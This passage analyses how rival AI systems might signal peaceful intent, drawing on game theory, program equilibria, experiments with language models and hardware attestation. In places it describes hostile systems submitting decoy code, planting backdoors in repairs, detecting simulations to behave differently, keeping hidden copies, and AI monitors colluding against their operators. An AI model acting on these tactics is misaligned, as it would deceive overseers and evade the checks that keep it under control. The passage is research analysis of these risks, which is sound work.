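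Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out and test a version of Kydd's model with two rounds. In each round, both sides choose at the same moment whether to cooperate. The second round has these payoffs:

| | Payoff to a peaceful party | Payoff to a hostile party |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
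| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

The first round is a rehearsal, with all payoffs multiplied by a factor *α*. Let *t* be the chance that the other side is peaceful, which Kydd calls trust. The rehearsal reveals each side's type if peaceful sides cooperate and hostile ones defect.

A hostile party gains *α* by defecting in the rehearsal, whatever the other side does. If it cooperates instead, it appears peaceful and has a chance *t* of exploiting a trusting partner in the second round, which is worth 2. It therefore defects in the rehearsal only if *α* is at least 2*t*. A peaceful party that cooperates in the rehearsal gains *α* if the other side is peaceful and loses *α* if it isn't, but it also has a chance *t* of earning 2 in the second round. It cooperates as long as *α*(1 − 2*t*) is at most 2*t*.

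| Chance that the other side is peaceful | Smallest rehearsal that exposes hostile parties | Largest rehearsal that peaceful parties will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 | No limit |
| 90% | 1.80 | No limit |

Kydd concludes that peaceful parties can always find a way to reassure each other if they have any trust at all, though they must begin with a smaller rehearsal when they have less of it. A small rehearsal can expose hostile parties when trust is low because a hostile party that expects most others to be hostile too has little chance of finding a victim later, so it takes what it can get at once.

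Critics of this view, known in international relations as offensive realists, call it a Goldilocks problem because they think a gesture is nearly always either so small that hostile states make it too or so risky that peaceful ones don't dare. The table shows that a gesture between these extremes is possible in principle, but also why the critics may often be right in practice. At 5% trust, the rehearsal has to be between 10% and 11% of the size of the real thing, and two suspicious rivals would need to know each other's beliefs and payoffs very precisely to hit that range.

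High trust also has a drawback, because small tests of good faith would not expose the few hostile systems in a mostly peaceful population. If 90% of systems are peaceful, a hostile one will cooperate in any rehearsal less than 1.8 times as important as the later interaction, and then betray its partner.

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all students, play this game for money at Purdue University. A computer gave each player peaceful or hostile payoffs and told them how likely the other player was to be peaceful. In the smallest rehearsals, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated were peaceful, so cooperation was weak evidence of peaceful intent. In the largest rehearsals, nearly 85% of those who cooperated were peaceful, but fewer peaceful players risked cooperating. As Kydd's theory predicts, peaceful pairs were most likely to cooperate in the second round after a rehearsal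 of intermediate size.

But they cooperated much less than the model predicts. When the chance of meeting a peaceful player was only one in three, between 60% and 80% of peaceful pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even after rehearsals of intermediate size. Low initial trust did more harm than the model predicts. AI systems might calculate the right rehearsal size better than students do, but that would not help a system whose partner was too suspicious to cooperate.

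### Can a rival tell defence from attack?

Giving up the means of attack is a good signal only if a system can still defend itself without them. In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the danger between states that only want security depends on whether attack has an advantage over defence and whether the weapons used to attack differ from those used to defend.

If offensive and defensive weapons look the same, a peaceful state that arms to protect itself frightens its neighbours, and the danger is greatest when attack also has the advantage. If the weapons look different, a peaceful state can buy only defensive ones. A state planning conquest can't do the same without giving up its plans, so its purchases reveal its intentions. The separating condition likewise requires a signal that is harder for an aggressive state to send than for a peaceful one.

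Jervis gives the example of Russia's railways, which had a broader gauge than those of its neighbours. The difference hindered any army that depended on trains to cross the border, including Russia's own. Gorbachev's gestures also reduced the Soviet Union's ability to attack more than its ability to defend itself. In December 1988 he announced the withdrawal of six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, together with units trained to force river crossings.

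Attack can have an advantage over defence in two senses. Offsetting a dollar spent on attack may take more than a dollar of defence, which encourages a gradual arms race. Or, given the weapons both sides already have, the side that strikes first may gain an advantage, which encourages a sudden war. Ou's probability *q*, the chance that a strike succeeds, measures the second kind of advantage.

The same software can often be used for attack or defence. A program that searches for security flaws can help its owner repair them or break in through them, and a system good at one task will usually be good at the other. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage makes the broader point that AI is a general-purpose technology and the same system can serve harmless and harmful ends. He considers it hard to signal good intentions credibly, but "not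 obviously impossible".

Some capabilities are more clearly suited to either attack or defense. Hidden access to a rival's network is useful for spying and sabotage but does little to protect one's own, while a backup on a disconnected machine is of little use for breaking into a rival's network.

Even a purely defensive step can alarm a rival if it comes at the wrong moment. Quek describes how John F. Kennedy started a civil defence programme during the Berlin crisis of 1961 and evacuated the families of American personnel from Guantanamo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Both steps made American threats more believable by reducing the harm the United States would suffer in a war, though neither would have helped it win a battle. An AI system that suddenly scattered backups of itself during a dispute could alarm its rival in the same way, even though the ability to survive a first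 strike makes restraint safer for both sides. It would do better to create the backups openly, when there is no dispute.

### Candidate signals for AI systems

A sacrifice is evidence about whoever minds the loss. The chips an AI system runs on usually belong to its operator, so a system that gives some away is giving away someone else's property. If it doesn't care about the operator's losses, this is no sacrifice for the system. An operator's sacrifice, like a developer's assurance, may reveal little about the system.

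A second difficulty is that software can be copied. A state that scraps a missile has one fewer, but a system that deletes an attack program may have kept another copy. The candidate signals below differ in how far they avoid these problems and in how much danger they create.

| Candidate | Who bears the cost? | Can a copy or backup undo it? | Does it leave the sender open to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
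| Giving up computing power | Mainly the operator | Yes, if a copy can run on hidden or rented machines | Yes, because defence needs computing power too |
| Accepting narrower permissions | The system, and the operator if the system becomes less useful | Yes, if any copy escapes the limits | Only if the limits also prevent defence or retaliation |
| Disclosing a flaw in the rival's software | Whoever might have used the flaw | No, once the rival has repaired it | Hardly |
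| Disclosing a capability | Whoever relied on surprise | No | Somewhat, because the rival can prepare for it or copy it |
| Handing over assets | Mainly the operator | Yes for data and software, no for money or chips | Yes, because the rival grows stronger |
| Helping the rival's defence | The operator pays for the work, and a hostile system loses its target | No, unless the help contains a hidden weakness | Not directly, but the rival has less to fear from retaliation |

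Outsiders can count *computing power*, which makes it useful for signaling. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes it as traceable and quantifiable, with a highly concentrated supply chain, though monitoring it would not be quite like monitoring uranium. But chips are useful for almost anything, so peaceful and hostile systems may value them about equally. In that case, giving them up would be no better a signal of peaceful intent than burning money. Giving up chips could distinguish peaceful systems from hostile ones if an attack needed far more computing power than ordinary work does. That might be true of a plan that required an enormous number of copies of a system to act at once, but probably not of a single break-in.

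*Narrower permissions* come closer to meeting the separating condition. An operator could prevent a system from changing anything on machines outside its own network, or from starting new copies of itself. These limits would barely affect a system that writes reports or schedules deliveries, but they would block a hostile system's means of attack. But an operator can restore permissions in moments, so the signal is only as credible as the rival's ability to check that every copy remains under the limits. The operator should also keep some way to retaliate that does not depend on the system, because a rival that expects no retaliation has more reason to attack.

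Disclosing a vulnerability gives a rival a way in, but it may not be a believable signal of peaceful intent. A peaceful system that left the flaw open would be in real danger, whereas a hostile one could repair it an hour later or reveal a flaw in a decoy. A signal needs to be more costly for a hostile system than for a peaceful one, and this disclosure may be less so.

Reporting a flaw in the rival's software is a much better signal, since the rival can repair the flaw and the report can't be taken back. But a hostile system loses less by reporting one flaw if it knows of others. Suppose each flaw it knows of has an even chance of still working on the day of the attack, independently of the others. If it knows of only one and reports it, its chance of getting in falls from 50% to zero. If it knows of five and reports one, the chance falls only from 97% to 94%. The rival can't tell how many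 flaws were left out, so a single report is weak evidence. A long series of reports is stronger evidence, especially if the rival's own searches then find no unreported flaws.

*Disclosing a capability* hurts a system that was counting on surprise, but it also proves that the sender could attack. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that leaders should consider whether, how and through which channels to reveal a capability, and warns of a tension between openness and security. A private description with advice on how to guard against the capability would probably reassure a rival more than a public demonstration on a live target.

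Handing over assets is the weakest candidate, because a hostile system may expect to get them back. If it gives its rival chips worth 8 and has a 70% chance of later seizing everything the rival owns, its expected loss is only 2.4, while a peaceful system would lose the full 8. A deposit with a third party avoids this problem if an attacker could not also seize it, and it doesn't strengthen the rival.

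*Helping the rival's defence* lowers the chance that the helper's own strike would succeed. In the example from *Dark Forest Theory* in the first section, strikes by either side succeed 70% of the time, and a peaceful party strikes only if it puts the chance of being attacked above 30%. Suppose system A helps system B until A's strikes succeed only 20% of the time, while B's still succeed 70% of the time. If the model is adjusted for this difference and still leaves out the cost of striking, a peaceful A would strike only if it put the chance of an attack by B above 80%. B has less to fear from A because a hostile A's strike would probably fail, and a peaceful but nervous A is less likely to strike.

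The help also makes striking first less dangerous for B, whose risk of being destroyed in the attempt falls from 21% to 6% because A's return strike will probably fail. If the two systems help each other, so that each side's strikes succeed only 20% of the time, restraint becomes the risk-dominant choice for both. Each would have to inspect the repairs it received, because a hostile system might supply one that contains a backdoor.

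### When the prize is too large

The losses needed to make a signal believable depend on what a hostile system could gain. Patell and Guest discuss the extreme case of a decisive strategic advantage, in which powerful AI lets one state get its way on everything indefinitely. They stress that such an advantage may not be technically possible. If it were, the state could promise restraint now, accept whatever losses the signal required, wait until it had the advantage and then break its promise. To prevent this, the penalty would have to exceed anything even a very aggressive government could hope to gain.

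In the earlier example, suppose the advantage makes trust worth 5,000 to a hostile system instead of 50, while it remains worth 10 to a peaceful one. The signal would then have to cost the hostile system at least 500 times as much as the peaceful one. Perhaps no one has 5,000 to deposit, and a neutral party that wrongly kept the money more than one time in 500 would drive peaceful systems away. A system that gained the advantage might also be strong enough to take its deposit back. Patell and Guest add that reputation offers little protection here, because other states can punish a broken promise only if they still have some power over whoever broke it. They also say that sums that seem large today could become trivial if AI produced enormous economic growth.

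Giving up the means of attack answers part of the objection, because a hostile system that does so loses the prize, however large it is. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an act that makes an attack very difficult or impossible. But a decisive advantage might come from general ability rather than from any particular weapon. A peaceful system would then have to give up much of what makes it useful, and could easily lose more than 10 by doing so.

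A weaker signal can also be enough if the rival is uncertain. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the other side will reach it, and that the other side would use it to destroy anyone. If the rival gave each of these an independent 50% chance, it would put the danger at 12.5%, below the 30% at which a peaceful party would strike in the *Dark Forest Theory* example. A signal would then only have to keep the rival's estimate below that threshold, rather than prove peaceful intent.

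The other reply is to proceed gradually. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* recommends a series of small agreements in which each side can test the other's good faith without risking much. No single step then requires too great a sacrifice, and the rivals can begin before either has a decisive advantage. But Kydd's model suggests that small tests will not expose a patient enemy. A hostile party that is sure its partner is peaceful will cooperate in an early test unless that test is at least twice as important as what follows. No early test is that important when a decisive advantage is at stake later, so such a party would keep every small promise until the last one.

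Gradual steps are more promising if each makes the final attack less likely to succeed. Suppose two rivals take turns repairing each other's weaknesses, so that the success rate of a strike falls from 70% to 60%, then 50%, then 40%. In Ou's model, with one system in ten hostile, restraint becomes the safer choice once the rate drops below 45%. Three rounds would therefore be enough, and they would protect even a system that had misjudged its partner. The early rounds are dangerous because a hostile system can see that its chances are about to get worse and may strike while they are still good.

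## Can AI systems bind themselves by letting rivals read their code?

A deposit makes it expensive for a system to break its promise, but the system can still break it. Software might allow a stronger commitment. If a system hands its decision over to a program that its rival can read before either side acts, the rival can work out what the system will do without trusting its promise.

When players can read each other's programs, game theorists call the stable outcomes program equilibria. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) credits Howard with introducing the idea in 1988 and Tennenholtz with formalising it in 2004. In theory, readable programs allow cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma that the rivals play only once, where talk should be useless. But the theory assumes that the program a rival reads is the one that will act, which is hard to establish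 for AI systems.

### A program that recognises its own text

In the prisoner's dilemma from the second section, each side gets 3 if both cooperate (hold back) and 1 if both defect (attack). A side that defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. The two sides now submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's text and then picks an action. In Tennenholtz's solution, both sides submit the same program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

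The texts match, so both programs cooperate. If one side submits something else, it does worse:

| What one side submits | What the matching program does | Payoff to that side |
|---|---|---|
| The same program | Cooperates | 3 |
| A program that always cooperates | Defects | 0 |
| A program that always defects | Defects | 1 |
| Any other program | Defects | 1 at most |

Letting rivals read code solves the problem with retaliation described in the second section, where the threat failed against an attacker that could destroy its victim before the victim could respond. Here the other program sees the planned attack in the attacker's code and attacks at the same moment, so the attacker never gets the payoff of 5.

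Readable programs make better outcomes possible, but mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because if both sides submit programs that always defect, neither gains by changing its own. Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself, and some of these outcomes are very unequal. Suppose both sides submit the same program, under which A always cooperates and B cooperates 40% of the time, but each defects if the two programs differ. A gets 1.2 on average and B gets 4.2, but A would get at most 1 by submitting any other program.

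The solution is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment has no effect on behavior. Two developers working separately would never write identical programs, so their systems would have to agree on a text in advance.

### Proofs and simulations

One fix is for each program to search for a proof, up to a set length, that the other will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced this approach, and a 2016 paper extended it to programs with limited resources. If such a program's proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit the program.

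Two copies of this program will cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is high enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Let P be the statement that both copies cooperate. If a short enough proof of P exists, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. A proof of P therefore exists, and both copies will find it if it is within the length limit.

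The result depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, compared this program with its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other side will defect:

| Program | Against a copy of itself | Against the other program |
|---|---|---|
| Defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation | Both cooperate | It defects and the other cooperates |
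| Cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection | Both defect | It cooperates and the other defects |

A lenient program that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect does worse, against either itself or a stricter program, than the stricter program, which cooperates only if it can prove its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of the lenient program defect because finding a proof that they will defect makes them defect, just as finding a proof of cooperation makes two copies of the stricter program cooperate. When the two programs meet, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in any proof that one could find gives an equally long proof that the other could find. They must therefore take opposite actions, and since no opponent can exploit the stricter program, it defects while the lenient one cooperates.

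Finding proofs requires a precise mathematical description of the other program and a lot of computation. Duclaux and colleagues call the search impractical and worked out the outcomes by mathematical argument instead of running the programs. No general method can determine how every possible program will behave, so a peaceful system with complicated code could fail the test and provoke an attack.

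The other repair uses simulation instead of proof. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability *ε*. The rest of the time it runs the other program against itself and copies the result. Two such programs produce a chain of nested simulations, which ends when one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. Each program above it in the chain then copies that cooperation. With *ε* = 5%, reaching the end of the chain takes 20 steps on average. An opponent that always defects gets cooperation only 5% of the time, and its average payoff is 1.2, well below the 3 it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move.

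In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider simulation relatively robust because it responds to what a program does, not how it is written. But the simulations can multiply when there are more than two players. Cooper and colleagues show that with three players, each simulation starts 2 − 2*ε* new ones on average. At *ε* = 5% that is 1.9, so the tenth level alone would contain about 600 simulations.

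A simulation is informative only if the simulated program can't detect the simulation. Otherwise, a hostile program could cooperate whenever its opponent simulates it and defect in the real encounter. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to recognise that they are being tested.

### Disclosure with conditions

Even rivals that can bind themselves may fight because they disagree about who would win. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries that dispute a territory. Country A offers a split, and if country B refuses it, they go to war. B knows whether its army is weak or strong, but A doesn't.

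Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. B would win with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, so a weak B will accept a share of 0.2 and a strong B will insist on 0.6. If A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is strong, offering 0.2 earns A 0.68 on average, while offering 0.6 earns it only 0.4. A therefore makes the low offer, which leads to war one time in five.

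In Di Giovanni and Clifton's example, B could prevent a war with A by letting A's inspectors see that its army is strong. But B also has a weak point in one of two places, and the inspectors would discover which. A would then attack that point, so a strong B refuses the inspection and goes to war. AI systems would have the same problem if the code that proved their strength also revealed their security flaws.

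The two sides can solve this by each submitting a program that reveals its secrets only if the other side's program also does so and won't exploit what it learns. Otherwise, the program punishes the other side. A strong B could then safely prove its strength, and the two might agree on 0.7 for B and 0.3 for A, which gives each 0.1 more than war would. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain every efficient outcome in which each side does at least as well as it would under punishment. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make one side better off without making another worse off.

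They also show how to build these programs by extending Oesterheld's simulation method. All the programs read the same random signal, so they cooperate outright at the same moment, and the simulations end even with many players. This leaves a small opening for cheats, who can gain up to about 2% of the largest payoff in the game if *ε* is 1%.

For AI agents, Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest a secure box. Each agent puts a copy of itself inside, where the copies can read each other's full code but cannot act on the outside world. They report only what both sides have agreed to disclose, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send anything else. No mediator has to make decisions, but somebody must build the box and both sides must trust it. Di Giovanni and Clifton describe the whole framework as an ideal that neither current AI systems nor human institutions can achieve.

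### What language models do with readable programs

Until recently, only theorists read these programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read them too. They took 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated.

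The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with random characters, its accuracy fell only to 84%, so it did not depend much on the names. Models made more mistakes on programs that used randomness. An error rate of 12% may be too high if one wrong judgement could be fatal. These programs were also not written to mislead a reader, whereas a hostile system could write thousands of programs, test them on a similar model and submit one that the model misjudged. Newer models would probably read code better, but they would also be better at writing misleading code.

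In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each contest had ten stages, and each stage was a game of ten rounds. The programs could read each other's code while they played, and between stages the agents could study the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped, including in how they wrote their code.

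Deceptive agents often tried to exploit their opponents and were the only ones that regularly wrote code meant to mislead, but they did not score much better than their opponents. All three kinds of agent scored highest against cooperative agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful kinds of agent become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, both a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take coins at each other's expense, agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced the other two kinds.

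These results don't show that reading code made the agents more cooperative. Each game lasted ten rounds, so a program could reward cooperation and punish defection without looking at the other's code, and many came to do so. The programs examined the opponent's code much more in the first stage than later, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and closer to tit for tat. A rival that fears a decisive first strike has no earlier rounds to learn from. A better test would compare single-round games with and without access to the code.

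### How much does a rival need to see?

The original form of program equilibrium assumes that each program can read all of the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues examined what happens when each program gets only a hint about which of eight programs it faces. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the hint removes, from 0 to 1. They also varied the programs' caution. A program with 80% caution cooperates only if it estimates at least an 80% chance that it faces an opponent with which it would cooperate.

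Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. At a caution of 80%, with hints based on how the programs behave, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 50%, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These numbers depend on the choice of eight simple programs and on assuming one of two possible answers to an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under the other answer, cooperation still appears at high transparency, but without a single threshold.

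A theorem in the same paper applies more directly to AI systems. If each side can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the rival but acts differently, sharing programs makes no difference, and the possible outcomes are exactly those of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual attack. In a stag hunt, restraint remains possible, but sharing programs doesn't help the rivals reach it. Sharing code can therefore help only if a rival would notice a change in how the system would act, which it might be unable to do even after reading a great deal of the code.

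Duclaux and colleagues see cooperation between AI systems as a danger, because systems that are supposed to monitor each other might collude. Transparency that reassures rival systems could also help them act together against the people who run them.

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, ask whether systems that learn by trial and error would discover cooperation. In their basic model, each side has one adjustable number. Its chance of cooperating rises with its own number plus *γ* times the rival's, so *γ* measures how strongly each side responds to what it sees in the other. Let *R* be the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* from mutual defection, *T* from exploiting a cooperator and *S* from being exploited. A selfish learner that starts from even odds moves towards cooperation if *γ* is greater than

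*γ*\* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*)/(*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*).

With the payoffs used above, *γ*\* is 3/7, or about 0.43. Around even odds, a side that becomes slightly more cooperative loses 1.5 per unit of added probability, but it also makes the rival more cooperative, which gains it 3.5 times *γ* per unit. In a stag hunt, *γ*\* is zero or less, so learning that starts from even odds favours cooperation even if neither side can see into the other.

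This result depends on a link between the two sides that is built into the model. When neural networks started with no response to each other and had to learn how strongly to respond, they did not reliably find the cooperative solution, even though they could represent it. The model also gives each side full access to the other's parameters, so neither can secretly stop responding.

### Inspecting a copy

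AI systems may be better than people or states at letting rivals read them, because software can be copied. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, written for a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that advanced systems could copy themselves and let rivals examine the copies until the rivals understood what the originals had committed to do. The essay also mentions that both sides could build a successor together to carry out a treaty.

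Clifton gives three reasons why advanced systems might fight anyway:

- *Competitive pressure.* Designing a more transparent system could take time and effort, and a rival could use the delay to get ahead.
- *The order in which capabilities arrive.* Systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they are able to inspect one another.
- *Limits of computation.* The only way to find out how willing a complex system is to fight may be to run expensive simulations of it, and even then it could be hard to verify that the system has disclosed everything.

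Some systems may also not mind conflict much. Clifton considers pure spite unlikely, but notes that training that rewards a system for outperforming its opponents could make it willing to accept losses to harm them.

A more basic objection is that a rival can't verify that the code it is shown governs the other system's behaviour. As with exchanged activations, a hostile system could share a peaceful program and use a different one to make decisions. Di Giovanni and Clifton acknowledge this problem. A digital signature wouldn't solve it, because it shows who vouches for a file, not whether the system runs on it.

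How much an inspection proves depends on how often it catches decoys. Suppose one system in ten is hostile, every hostile system submits a decoy, and true copies always pass. If the inspectors catch nine decoys in ten, a pass lowers the chance that the system is hostile from 10% to about 1%. If they catch none, the chance stays at 10%, however carefully they read the code. Special hardware might prove which program a machine is running, but a system may also have copies on machines the rival doesn't know about.

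Handing over a true copy is also risky because the receiver can practise attacks on it. If exchanging copies raised the success rate of strikes from 70% to 95% in Ou's model, the share of hostile parties above which peaceful ones attack would fall from 30% to 5%. If one party in ten were hostile, every peaceful party would then attack too. A secure box would reduce this danger by keeping the copies away from the rivals.

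### Reading weights

A rival might learn little even from a true copy. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, billions of numbers adjusted in training, which aren't written as rules such as "defect if the other side defects". According to Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, it is impractical for one network to take another's weights as input, and different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. Di Giovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers deliberately coordinated.

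Lin and colleagues propose that agents express their strategies as ordinary source code, which language models can interpret. This makes the strategy readable, but it commits the agent only if the agent can't act outside the program. A system that submits a ten-line program but keeps its own access to the network has only stated its intentions.

Cooper and colleagues mention that the program could also be a prompt. In the conquest game described earlier, an instruction to deceive helped agents win, and their rivals could not see it. Showing rivals the prompt would expose such an instruction. But the same prompt can produce different behaviour in different models, and a developer could train a model to deceive without any instruction.

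Copies of the same model have an advantage here because they can confirm that their weights are identical by comparing short fingerprints of the files, and each could simulate the other by running itself. But two copies with identical weights may still act differently if their instructions differ.

### Commitment also makes threats believable

A system that can bind itself to keep the peace can also bind itself to carry out a threat. Suppose A demands some of B's chips, worth 6 to A, and threatens to attack if B refuses. If A attacks, A loses 2 and B loses 10. If A can't bind itself, B can ignore the threat, because A would only lose by carrying it out. But if B can read A's code and see that A will attack automatically after a refusal, B has to take the demand seriously.

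Such a threat can also lead to an actual attack. Suppose the chips are worth 6 to half of all possible opponents and 12 to the rest, and A can't tell which kind it faces. Opponents of the first kind give in, since they would lose more in an attack. The others refuse, and A's program attacks them. A gains 6 half the time and loses 2 half the time, an average profit of 2, so it is willing to make the threat. A's power to commit therefore turns a peaceful situation into one in which half of all encounters end in an attack. If A could find out which kind of opponent it faced, it would threaten only those that would give in, so the attacks would stop but the extortion would continue.

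Clifton argues that even if perfect commitment and disclosure would end such conflicts, a partial improvement in either could make them worse. One remedy mentioned in the essay is a surrogate goal. A developer would design its system to respond to threats of some harmless act, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it responds to threats against things people value. A rival could then get the same concessions by threatening the harmless act, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. But the rival would have to believe that the system really had this goal, which again requires it to see inside the system.

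### The race to commit first

When two systems can both make binding demands, each has a reason to make its demand first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this for agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent ignores whether a demand is unfair or whether its rival created the situation on purpose, so it gives in to a rival that has already bound itself if doing so has better expected consequences than fighting. Kokotajlo warns that committing too early can end in disaster.

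Suppose two systems must divide 100 chips, and each binds itself to demand either 40 or 60 before it knows what the other has done. If the demands add up to more than 100, they fight and both get nothing. A demand of 40 always succeeds. A demand of 60 succeeds only if the other side demands 40, so it is the better choice if the chance of that is more than two in three. If each system puts the chance at 70%, each expects 42 chips from the high demand and 40 from the low one, so both demand 60 and they fight. Neither has miscalculated, and more credible commitments would not help, because both demands are already fully credible.

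A fast channel lets rivals talk before they commit, but it makes the problem worse because one of them can announce a binding demand within milliseconds, before the other has worked out what would be fair. Being able to read code can even be a disadvantage, because a system that reads its rival's binding demand has an incentive to adapt to it, while one that commits without looking leaves its rival to adapt. Each may therefore avoid reading the other's program until it has committed to its own, which defeats the purpose of making programs readable.

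Programs that respond to each other could avoid some of these clashes. Clifton suggests layers of conditional commitments, in which two sides switch to an agreed method of bargaining if their demands conflict. In the example, each program could demand 60 but accept 50 if the other contained the same clause. This works only if both include the clause, so against a rival that demands 60 no matter what, a program must either give in, which rewards stubbornness, or fight.

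It is unclear whether more intelligent systems would escape the race. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post, originally argued that a superintelligence could resist the pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. In April 2025 its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in that argument. The revised claim is only that the proposed solution could keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

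The race to commit first is less dangerous when the commitments are only about restraint. Two demands for 60 chips conflict, but two programs that each hold back if the other does are compatible, whichever side commits first. If each rival can verify that the other's program really controls what it does, they could first bind themselves not to attack, and only later commit to demanding a share of anything.

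## Can a rival check that an AI system's limits on itself are real?

When a system submits a program as a promise of restraint, the promise is reassuring only if the system cannot depart from the program. The same is true of simpler promises, such as staying off a network or using no more than a certain number of chips. A verifiable self-limitation is a restriction that a system accepts on its own capabilities or options and that a rival can check.

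Engineers can already check some of an AI system's limits on itself on a machine they know about. Showing that there is no hidden machine is much harder, and searching for one can expose unrelated secrets.

### What a system could limit

Whether the system or its operator set a limit matters less to a rival than whether anyone could lift it unnoticed.

| What is limited | Evidence that the limit holds | What the evidence leaves open |
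|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip counts, power readings, records of traffic in and out of a data centre | Chips at undeclared sites |
| Network access | Proof that traffic passes through a gateway running agreed software | Connections from other copies of the system |
| Permissions | Proof of which software grants them, and a log of changes | Whether the remaining permissions are harmless |
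| Retained information | Proof that a program deletes the data after using it | Copies that someone made elsewhere |
| Allowed actions | A checked proof before each action | Actions that bypass the checker |

Some of these limits would also be evidence of peaceful intent, because a hostile system would lose far more by accepting them than a peaceful one would.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, examines how states could check each other's large AI projects. Inspectors would have to confirm that operators use AI chips as declared, and to rule out undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centres.

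The paper proposes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could start on the last three with relatively little preparation. Until research advances, it will probably still be possible to circumvent the three technical sources. Whistleblower programmes and interviews only work if people know what is going on, and fewer people will know when a system runs with little human help.

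Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. A rival AI system may worry about much smaller operations, because a copy of a trained model can run on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a machine prove to a distant party which software it has started. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that shields the code and data inside it from the rest of the machine. Suppose system A wants to prove to system B that A's traffic passes through a gateway program that blocks all connections to B's servers. The procedure has four steps:

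1. A's protected area loads the gateway program and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the program.
2. B sends a random number, so that A can't reuse an old answer.
3. The hardware puts the fingerprint and the number into a report and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. B checks the signature and the number, and compares the fingerprint with that of the program the two sides agreed on.

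If everything in the attestation matches, B has evidence that a genuine protected area started the agreed program. Unlike an ordinary digital signature, attestation can therefore show what one machine is running. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of that evidence depends on the hardware, an up-to-date list of approved software, and how far B trusts the manufacturer.

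B no longer has to take A's word for what the machine is running, but it has to trust whoever made the hardware and guards its keys. In a rented data centre, that includes the cloud provider. A customer may accept this, but a rival may not if it suspects the manufacturer of favouring the other side. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features inside chips.

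*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method for rivals that share no trusted chip maker. An inspector records fingerprints and times for all traffic in and out of a data centre. If the operator can later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic, the inspector has evidence that the data centre did nothing else. The method does not cover computers outside the data centre.

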